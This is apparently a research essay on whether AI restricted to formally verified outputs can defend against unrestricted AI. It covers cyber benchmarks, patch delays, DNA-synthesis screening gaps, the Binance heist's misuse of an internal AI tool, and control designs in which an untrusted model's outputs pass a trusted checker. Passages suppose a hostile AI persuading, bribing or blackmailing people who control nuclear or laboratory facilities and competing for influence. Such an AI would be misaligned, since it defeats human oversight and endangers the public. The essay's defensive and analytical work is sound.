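AI cyber capability was already growing quickly before Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that projection as well.

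### Industrial systems and real devices

Factories, power stations and water plants use control systems that differ from office computers, and for a while these were harder for AI to attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated industrial control system, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

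Simulations may leave out whatever makes a real device difficult to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more informative on this point, because the company's FrontierCyber tests ask models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rates were as follows:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
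| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI. Still, one model succeeded in every completed run against Zero Energy but failed most of the medium and hard challenges on real products.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second criterion. Irregular's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra had not fully met the first, since it solved none of the hardest challenges. The best-protected equipment may therefore have a little more time than company networks.

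### How long the lead lasts

Most attackers cannot use OpenAI's best model with its safeguards off. They can use open-weight models, which anyone may download and strip of safeguards. In mid-2026 the institute measured how far these models trail the frontier. AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open model with the closed model that performed about as well:

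| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Type of test | Gap | Cost, open against closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Separate cyber tasks | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 per run |

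For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a model with similar hacking ability will become available for anyone to download between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. The date could be earlier, because the older GPT-6 Astra also beat Zero Energy. It could also be later, since the institute warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

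Developers of open models can shorten the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Learning from the stronger model's worked answers spares them some of the trial and error its developer went through. But they can copy only what they can get the model to produce. If safeguards block most requests for hacking, they will have few examples of hacking to train on, although skill at ordinary programming would carry over and help with attacks too. Distillation also cannot begin until outsiders have access. A company that gives a new model only to selected defenders for three months delays the copying by about that long, provided none of those defenders leaks the model's outputs. During that time, everyone else has to defend themselves without the model.

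Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argues that reaching the frontier costs more every year, but matching what the frontier could do a year or two ago costs less. Attempts to stop a capability from spreading will therefore probably fail eventually, but people usually see the spread coming and can use the time to prepare for everyone having the capability. The institute similarly describes its own measurement as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act first.

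Defenders can begin preparing before a model is released. OpenAI warned about Astra in August, about three months before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Defenders who believed the warning could start replacing old equipment straight away, but they could not yet use the new model to search for flaws or write proofs.

The buffer also protects only against attackers who have to wait for the same AI. A rival state with its own frontier models has them as soon as anyone does, and someone who steals a model before release has it sooner than the public. The lead time over these defectors is zero or less, so defenders can't count on finishing first. Open-weight users, who do have to wait, are far more numerous, but most are probably less dangerous.

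### Cheaper attacks

A capability can exist for some time before most attackers can afford to use it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate excludes the cost of training the model, and nobody knows whether the same rate applies to hacking.

If it did, the $168 median run against Zero Energy would cost about $13 a year later. A criminal with $10,000 could afford about 60 such runs now and 770 then. In the tolerance model, the yearly risk depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If attempts also rose 13-fold, defences would have to cut that chance to a thirteenth to keep the risk the same. Attempts would probably rise by less, because an attacker also needs a target worth attacking and a way to profit from it.

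Falling costs help defenders too, because proofs should become cheaper at a similar rate. A defender has to prove a library only once for everyone who uses it, while attackers pay again for each new target. But only people who install the proven library benefit.

### From the proof to the machine

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, May 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity, and said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. If maintainers could together check and fix 100 flaws every working day, they would finish the serious ones in about three months, which is within the lead time, but the whole list would take about eleven months.

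A fix does nothing until somebody installs it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and about 8% of these flaws were still open after a year. These figures predate the current surge in AI-found flaws, which may have made organisations patch faster or overwhelmed them.

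As a rough calculation, suppose a verified version of some program takes one month to prove, the number of sites still running the old version then halves every two months, and attackers get comparable AI after six months. About 18% of sites would still be exposed at that point. If the proof took no time at all, 12.5% would be exposed. If the proof still took a month but sites installed updates twice as fast, about 3% would be exposed. Once AI has cut proof time to weeks, speeding up installation therefore helps much more than speeding up proofs further. The real numbers are probably worse, because steady halving would leave under 2% of sites exposed after a year, and Verizon found 8%.

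Releasing a fix can also increase the danger for those who are slow to install it, since attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. An AI that can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours would leave users much less time to update.

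One of the better arguments for proofs over patches is that a proof can reduce how often sites have to update. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, makes much the same case as Ammann for ending the race to patch. A library with 30 undiscovered memory errors might need 30 separate updates over several years, and a site that is slow to install them would be exposed after each one. If a proof leads programmers to remove all 30 errors at once, the site has to catch up only once. Anthropic's method works on existing compiled code, so nobody has to rewrite the library in a new language first, and the site's owner can install the verified version like any other update.

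Some equipment cannot be updated because the manufacturer may have closed or dropped support, or the device may have too little memory for newer software. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP three years before WannaCry and released an emergency patch for it only after the attack had begun. Controllers in power stations and chemical plants often stay in use for decades, and operators are reluctant to change software that works because a faulty update could stop the plant. Many operators wait for a planned shutdown to install updates, which may be more than six months away. Even if an AI can quickly write a proof about a new version of the software, these machines will not get that version in time.

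### What to protect first

Nobody will verify and update everything within a few months, so the order matters. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as its lower-risk option, verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines that already have concrete plans for adoption. It suggests combining this with other measures that work for larger programs and on shorter timelines.

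The condition about adoption is sensible, because verified software protects people only if it is installed. But popularity is a less reliable guide to what to verify if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A verified image-processing library on a billion phones would stop a great deal of crime and spying, but a few hundred power stations, water plants and laboratories may account for most of the risk of a disaster. To protect these sites, defenders should start with the places where an attack could do irreparable harm and work backwards to the programs through which an attacker could reach them. Some of those programs will be popular libraries, but others will be obscure control programs that no list of widely used software would include.

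The right measure also depends on who can change the equipment, and how quickly:

| Target | Who updates it | What is realistic within about six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online service run by one company | The company, centrally | Replace exposed components with verified ones |
| Phones and web browsers | The maker, mostly automatically | Include verified libraries in a routine update |
| Hospital or company network | Local staff, often too few | Update the programs that outsiders can reach, and limit what each account can do |
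| Industrial controller | The operator, at a planned shutdown | Put a verified filter in front of it until then |
| Device that nobody supports | Nobody | Put a verified filter in front of it, disconnect it or replace it |

The filter in the last two rows could be a firewall like the one Dalrymple hopes to build. It would let defenders protect a controller without changing its software. One design could serve many kinds of old equipment, so the proof would need only small changes from site to site. The operator would still have to write a list of permitted commands for each plant, install the device, and make sure no forgotten modem or maintenance laptop offers a way around it.

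These sites should not wait for evidence that open-weight models have caught up. The attackers most likely to be interested in a power station are hostile states, which are also the least likely to need a downloaded model, so the six-month window may not exist for the most dangerous targets. The window is more useful for hospitals, local governments and ordinary companies, whose most likely attackers are criminals using whatever AI they can get cheaply.

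## What about attacks that do not need a software flaw?

Even if a verified filter protects a power station's controllers, an attacker can still deceive or infect the people it depends on, or attack its transformers with a drone. As hardening removes software flaws, attackers looking for the easiest route will turn to biology, deception and physical force. How many defectors a society can tolerate therefore depends on whether defenders can prove that these attacks fail too, or at least make them much less likely to succeed.

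### Proofs at every stage of a biological attack

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proofs could stop even an engineered pandemic. They consider a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it over a city from drones, and then spreads its message with social-media bots. Under their plan, the equipment used at every stage would not work without a proof of safety. Design software would output only sequences proved safe for humans. Computer chips would run only certified AI, and chip factories would sell only chips with this check built in. DNA synthesisers, which turn digital sequences into physical DNA, would also need a proof, as would drones. Social-media accounts would require proof that a human was behind them.

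If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of four independent checks, the chance of getting past all four is one in 10,000. But a defector already has unrestricted AI and the chips to run it, so the checks on design software, chips and chip factories don't stop it. A contagious virus also spreads without drones or bots. Only the check on DNA synthesis remains, so the attacker's chance is 10%.

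### Can a machine prove that DNA is harmless?

Critics doubt that a synthesiser could ever make this check. Andrew Dickson, who raised the objection about the Mars rover, thinks nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesisers. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, this is because predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating an entire human body down to its molecules. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not know what much of our own genetic material does.

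Ammann replies that the verifier only has to rule out one step that every viral infection needs, entry into a cell, rather than predict the course of a disease. It would pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, that would be 90,000 pairs, each modeled in a tiny patch of membrane. This is a lot of work, but far less than simulating a body.

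The reasoning is similar to that behind the cautious line ratings in the power-grid model. A virus cannot multiply outside a cell, so any viral sequence that would make people ill must be able to get into a human cell. If the synthesiser refuses every sequence unless it can prove that the sequence could not get into a human cell, it blocks all the harmful ones, and nobody has to know what the virus would do next. It also refuses some useful sequences, such as those for gene therapies that have to enter cells to work.

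This is a good answer to Dickson's argument about simulating whole bodies, but only a partial answer to Hatfield-Dodds. The verifier would still need a proven limit on how two proteins can affect each other, which a prediction that is usually right does not provide. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

The bound on cell entry also leaves out some harms. A toxin can poison people without a virus, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that AI could create entirely new toxins. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that, in theory, many harmful constructs would not need any pathogen's sequence, so a proof about viral proteins might not apply to them. Some bacteria, such as the one that causes cholera, do damage from outside our cells. A check against human cells also does not protect crops or livestock.

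These gaps matter less if the aim is to prevent the end of civilisation. A contagious virus can start with one person and infect a billion, whereas a toxin does not spread from person to person. The bound would therefore cover most of the attacks that could end civilisation by succeeding once. The main exception is contagious bacteria.

Since a ban on everything that can enter a cell would block too much medicine, Ammann suggests a second step. Researchers would develop an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein, and synthesisers would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. Hospitals could make the antibodies on site, and a monitoring network would look for the proteins' genetic sequences in the environment. Ammann calls the result a "civilisational immune system". It would allow more medicine than the ban, but the guarantee would be weaker. A virus might still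 infect people, and they could be treated only if hospitals made enough of the antibody in time.

### How well screening works today

Many DNA suppliers already screen orders with software that compares each one with a database of dangerous sequences and flags close matches. This does not prove that an order is safe. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that although screening is meant to rule out risk, in practice it rules out only known threats and their close variants.

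Screening software is good at finding known threats. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the US standards agency NIST sent the tools' developers a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of the whole set correctly.

The tools face a harder test with dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned to look different. After researchers showed that such proteins could get past screening, developers patched their tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* tested four of the patched tools. Two reliably detected even smaller fragments than US guidance calls for, and the other two improved after further upgrades. These results are encouraging, but they came from the same cycle of attack and patch that verification is supposed to end, and the patching worked because well-meaning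 researchers found the weakness first.

The range of possible threats is also growing. *ADAPT* reports that in April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences said AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. That September, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. Screening could still detect them because they closely resembled a natural virus.

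A more basic weakness is that many suppliers may not screen at all. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says many of the largest suppliers screen, so the share of orders screened is probably higher than that fraction. But an attacker can choose a small supplier. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, says several studies have shown that a determined buyer can currently obtain hazardous sequences.

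Suppliers have much the same reason to skip screening as AI developers have to skip verification. They pay for it, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Screening is getting cheaper, though. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer's background cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, with no loss of accuracy.

### Is one careless supplier enough?

IFP thinks screening would reduce the risk meaningfully if about 80% of suppliers did it well and attackers could not tell which ones. It therefore rejects the view that this market is only as secure as its weakest supplier. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Thieves could not see which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars were equipped.

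A simple calculation shows how much depends on the attacker's ignorance. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders wherever suppliers use it, and an attacker is willing to make up to three attempts. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is then:

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker knows which do not | Attacker must guess, but can retry | Attacker must guess, and the first refusal leads to arrest |
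| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 99% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 63% | 28% |
| 100% | 27% | 27% | 10% |

If the attacker knows which suppliers do not screen, the weakest-link view is right and only universal screening helps. If the attacker has to guess, partial screening works, but it works much better when suppliers report refused orders and the police act on those reports. The third column illustrates why patchy screening achieves almost nothing in IFP's more detailed model, and why the benefits grow quickly once coverage exceeds 50 or 60%.

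IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers could use them to find suppliers that don't. This is awkward for a regime built on certificates that anyone can check. Public certificates help two AI developers decide whether to trust each other, but in a DNA market where only some suppliers screen, they also help attackers. Secrecy, however, makes progress harder to measure, because some suppliers without visible screening may be screening quietly.

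Even with 80% coverage and prompt arrests, the attacker in the table succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Fewer people may try, but a society that needs *q* to be one in 2,000 could not rely on screening alone. IFP describes screening as a way to buy time for other defences.

### Defences that need no proof

A virus has to spread before it can cause a catastrophe, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with software. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Starting from a single case, the tenth round of infection alone produces about 59,000 new ones. Now suppose air filters in buildings prevent half of all infections, and masks prevent 40% of the rest. Each infected person then infects 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak shrinks, and a single case leads to about ten in total.

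This works without anyone proving anything about the virus or even identifying it. The two measures together end the epidemic even though they let through 30% of infections, which would be a disastrous failure rate for a firewall. If each infected person would infect *R* others, defenders have to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is 67% when *R* is 3. If an attacker released a virus twice as contagious, defenders would have to prevent more than 83%, and the same filters and masks would no longer be enough.

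Early detection helps because outbreaks grow fast. In the unprotected example, responding two rounds sooner means facing about a ninth as many new cases. AI can also help with detection and treatment. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a pathogen so that a sensor can find it, and others that bind to influenza or the virus that causes COVID-19 and might become treatments.

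Vaccines can also reduce *R*, but IFP expects them, along with antibodies and protective equipment, to take years to develop and deploy even if AI speeds up the research. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, and low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. But a building's owner can install filters before anyone knows which virus is coming. As with verified software, most of the delay would be in installing them.

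### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, largely by deceiving its staff. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group. North Korea denies the accusation.

The attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on an advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had two interviews with a company that did not exist. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewer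 asked the engineer to download an "assignment", which installed malicious software on a work computer.

On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the first engineer's computer and a third engineer's. Nine days later they used the third engineer's computer and credentials stolen from the first engineer to begin emptying the wallets. They moved one currency out of five wallets within four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

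The hackers did not need a flaw in the wallet software, because they had real credentials, which the software accepted. It is less clear how they turned the AI tool against the other two computers, and a flaw may have helped them do that. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this tool was the only new element and that every other step was classic and required no AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence about what attackers can do with unrestricted AI, and better evidence that deception already works without it and that intruders can use a company's own AI. A gatekeeper that stopped the internal tool from changing anyone else's computer might have blocked the step on 20 October, so here a verified-only rule would protect the company that follows it.

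### What a specification can say about people

Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless large numbers make their behaviour predictable. With deception, large numbers make it predictable that somebody will be fooled. If each of 500 engineers has an independent 1% chance of falling for a fake interview, then on average five will, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1%. Training that halved each engineer's risk would raise the chance that nobody is fooled to only about 8%, so a specification that required every employee to recognise every deception would be useless.

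A specification can instead limit what happens after someone falls for a trick. Segal says there is no reliable way to spot a fake interview, although Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. Segal advises running strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. A verified kernel could add a proof that the code cannot escape, as seL4 did for the camera software on the HACMS aircraft.

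Binance could also specify that its wallets never send out more than $50 million an hour in total unless three named people approve on separate devices. In four hours without approvals, the hackers could then steal at most $200 million, however many other employees they had deceived. Another useful requirement is that no money leaves after someone presses a stop button. Binance had no button that stopped every transfer. The Straits Times reports that some withdrawals continued after the company suspended them, and that it had to build new procedures during the attack to revoke the hackers' authorisations. A program can check both requirements without judging anyone's honesty, because they are about amounts, signatures and times.

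The limit on transfers moves the problem to the three approvers. If each has an independent 5% chance of approving a fraudulent request, all three will approve it one time in 8,000. But if the same story would convince all of them, the chance is closer to 5%. A more persuasive AI would also raise each approver's chance of making a mistake, and nobody can prove a limit on that increase.

Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who control nuclear weapons and other dangerous facilities. They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware permits an action only when exact conditions are met. This works for a condition such as "five of these seven people have signed", but "the country is under attack" is much harder to verify, because an attacker can try to fool the sensors or the people who interpret their readings.

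Some deception never reaches a gate. A minister who believes a forged intelligence report could start a war through lawful orders. A digital signature can prove who sent a message but not that it is true, and the fictitious company that interviewed Binance's engineer could have signed all its messages. Proof that a social-media account belongs to a human has the same limit, since people can repeat lies that an AI wrote.

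Defenders can still make deception less likely to succeed. Segal observes that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal therefore recommends promising in advance that nobody will be punished for such a report. This costs little, and an earlier warning could save a great deal of money, but it does not guarantee that the deception will fail.

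### Someone else's drones

A proof about a drone covers only that drone. The HACMS tests suggest that an army or delivery company could use verified software to keep hackers from taking over its drones and turning them against it. That would not stop an attacker from using drones they had built or bought. Tegmark and Omohundro want every drone to have a check that stops it from flying without a proof of safety, but a hostile army would not install that check, and a hobbyist can build a drone without it from general-purpose parts.

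Tegmark and Omohundro grant that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of verified hardware. They suggest that sensitive equipment should detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys, and that some laboratories should automatically destroy dangerous materials if someone breaks in. Defenders might then be able to prove that an attacker who seizes a laboratory gets nothing usable, but not that the laboratory will survive an attack. Tegmark and Omohundro also note that attackers could deliberately trigger these mechanisms to disable equipment.

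Without a proof, defenders can try to keep up by spending more. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine when this works. One of their cases is a ship under missile attack. The attacker fires *A* missiles, and the ship divides *D* interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability *P*, and a missile that gets through hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is *QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

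Suppose *P* is 80%, *Q* is 1, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Then 4% of the missiles get through. Ten missiles cause 0.4 hits on average and a hundred cause four, so the ship is far worse off when both sides fire ten times as much. More spending would eventually favour the defender if interceptors could form a wall that no missile could pass, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

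Defensive drones may do better than interceptors. They can hover in place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would favour the defender. As swarms grow, attackers would probably benefit first.

### Which attacks can defenders rule out?

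According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, growing investment on both sides eventually favours the defender if three conditions hold: a full defence at any one point stops nearly all attacks there, the defender can afford a full defence at every point, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and deception to future work, but the conditions are useful there too.

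Deception fails the first condition, because training cannot make a person impossible to fool. Binance said it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 before one succeeded, which means it blocked about 98% of them. If AI let attackers try ten times as often and Binance blocked the same share, about ten attacks would succeed. As with the missile attack, the damage from deception therefore grows with the number of attempts, unless something other than human judgement limits it.

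DNA synthesis comes closer to meeting the conditions. IFP counts only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, so governments could plausibly cover nearly all of them. The first condition is harder to meet, because current screening misses some known threats and an unknown share of new ones. A proved bound on cell entry would meet that condition, at least for viruses that infect people.

On this basis, the routes rank roughly as follows, from the best prospects for defence to the worst:

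| Route of attack | What defenders can achieve |
| --- | --- |
| Taking over the defender's own drones and vehicles through their software | A guarantee, if the hardware and the specification are right |
| Deceiving staff in order to misuse a system | A guaranteed limit on the damage, but only a lower chance of deception |
| Releasing an engineered human virus | Improvement now, and perhaps a guarantee at the point of synthesis later |
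| Using toxins or other biological agents that the cell-entry bound misses | Improvement |
| Deceiving people who can do harm through lawful decisions | Improvement, which better persuasion may cancel out |
| Attacking with large drone swarms | Possibly improvement, after a period that favours attackers |
| Attacking with large numbers of missiles | Neither a guarantee nor, if both sides keep spending, lasting improvement |

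The routes at the bottom are not necessarily the most dangerous for a verified-only regime. Large missile forces belong to states, which the threat of retaliation may deter. A small group that released a virus might stay anonymous, and one successful attack could be enough. So until filters, monitoring and treatments are in place, engineered viruses are the strongest reason to keep unrestricted AI away from small groups, however well defenders have verified their software.

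## Can defenders limited to verified AI keep pace with unrestricted AI?

A verified-only regime could stop every attack and still be overtaken by a country outside it. Suppose the regime's members secure their power stations and laboratories perfectly, while the outside country uses unrestricted AI to make cheaper goods and better weapons. After a few decades, that country might own most of the world's industry and could then dictate terms to everyone else. To avoid this, members need verified AI that is nearly as useful as unrestricted AI.

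### Copying a rival's strategy

In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a similar idea to competition between people and an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is influence they can decide how to use later. If the AI gets rich by trading shares, for example, people can have their own AI make the same kinds of trades and keep the profits. Suppose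 the hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources. People could divide the other 99% among 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group does as well as the AI, people keep about 99% of the influence. The same reasoning applies if the rival is a company or a state.

Christiano thinks the assumption has exceptions, and several of them apply to a verified-only regime. The one he considers most important is that people may learn to build capable AI before they learn to make it do what they want. Members of the regime have a milder version of this problem, because they cannot use an AI without a guarantee, even if it would do exactly what they want.

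Another exception is that people need to stay alive, so a rival that cares less about human survival can threaten to release a plague. A reckless rival can also take gambles that others refuse. Better proofs would not help members copy these strategies, because members would not want to use them. Christiano also worries that people may hand their resources to an AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, when it isn't. Customers inside the regime would do something similar if they bought cheaper services from a defector.

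Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, adds that people cannot steal a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. Verification removes part of this difficulty, because a checker can confirm a proof about a plan that nobody understands. A verified-only defender can therefore copy such a plan, provided it can write down what "safe" means for it. If an AI proposes a strange sequence of switching commands for a power grid, the gatekeeper can check the predicted flows against the line ratings. But if a rival's AI wins an alliance through months of clever negotiation, defenders have no formula for distinguishing sentences that would inform a foreign minister from sentences that would manipulate one.

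How much the handicap matters depends on whether it is a one-time loss or slows growth every year. Christiano thinks that people who care less than an AI about the distant future would suffer only a one-time loss. Verification could be worse because it could slow growth every year. Suppose members start with 99% of the world's resources and a defector starts with 1%. If the defector doubles its resources every year and members grow by 90% a year, the defector catches up after about 90 years. If members grow by only 50% a year, the defector catches up after about 16 years.

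### Verified software against machine learning

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but denies that this could replace work on making general-purpose AI safe, partly because relying on such software alone would be uncompetitive. Explicit software, which follows rules somebody has written out, is unlikely to outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds thinks people should use explicit software where it performs better, but that there will be a "residual" of tasks that only machine learning does well, and somebody has to deal with the risks of using it for them.

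Recognising a tumour in a scan is a plausible example. Nobody has written down rules that work as well as a trained network, and proving things about the network itself is hard. Hatfield-Dodds says even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Analysts could simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but then their conclusions would not apply to the real model. Ammann largely agrees, and says that guaranteed safe AI does not involve trying to prove things about large models.

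The other objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that building only tools, which answer questions and take no action, is an unstable way to avoid dangerous AI agents. As soon as a company releases a tool, somebody will ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program can then turn the tool into an agent by carrying out the commands, reporting the result to the tool and asking again.

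Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Tegmark, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that AI does not need goals of its own to be useful. It could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. That describes a safe tool well, but it does not stop anyone from writing the loop. A gatekeeper on the robot would make the loop safe because it checks every command, whatever its source. Without one, the proofs cover only the individual answers. A tool might correctly prove that two cleaning products are each harmless alone, and the robot might then mix them and produce toxic gas.

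The tool objection is strong against a rule that only restricts what AI developers sell, but much weaker against one that puts the check where commands take effect. Members are also at a competitive disadvantage, because their loops have to wait for a check that defectors' loops skip.

### Letting an untrusted model do the searching

Members can use machine learning as well as explicit software if the regime verifies outputs. An unverified model can then search for answers using whatever it has learned, as long as each answer comes with a proof that a small trusted program can check. Omohundro describes this arrangement.

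This works because checking is often far easier than searching. To find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person could try dividing it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5 and so on) and would succeed on the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. No published method would let an ordinary computer factor a 600-digit product of two large primes in a reasonable time, but the same computer can check the factors in well under a second.

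Proofs are similar. If a proof has 50 steps and the model could apply any of 20 rules at each step, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences. A good model finds a correct one by guessing well, and the checker then has to confirm only 50 steps.

A proof that is quick to check can still be hard to find. A member's AI has to find both a good answer and a proof, while a defector's AI needs only the answer. If finding the proof takes nine times as much computing as finding the answer, members need ten times the defector's computing power to keep up. The extra computing is small when the proof is easy, as with a grid command that a gatekeeper can check directly. When no proof exists, or the model can't find one, members have to do without the answer.

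Aviation engineers already pair unverified controllers with backups, much as in the design Dalrymple describes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the standard version, called Simplex, in which the monitor and the backup are both verified and the main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. In one system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The pilot can fly as aggressively as the mission requires until the monitor predicts a collision.

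The backup limits what engineers can do with this design, since many good controllers are too complicated to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that the backup does not need to be verified either. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere the system can safely stay, such as an aircraft circling in empty airspace.
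3. A trusted module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

If either controller fails or the check runs late, the system continues with the old plan, so it stays safe no matter how bad the two controllers are. In one case study, neural networks steer 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks sometimes give unsafe commands, and without the checks two aircraft collide. With the checks, all 15 cross and stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

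Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller stays in charge at every step if it never gives a command from which recovery is impossible, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. This result matters more for competition, because a module that rejected every new plan would be perfectly safe but useless. When those three conditions hold, the check reduces performance only through the computing it uses. Real checks are more cautious and will reject some safe plans, so the performance lost depends on how often they do.

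Tests suggest that the performance lost to verification can be modest in flight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a safety filter around a neural network flying a simulated F-16, and notes that such filters can perform better than the cautious backup alone. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes September 2024 flights of a similar filter on a real, modified F-16 with a human pilot. The filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits.

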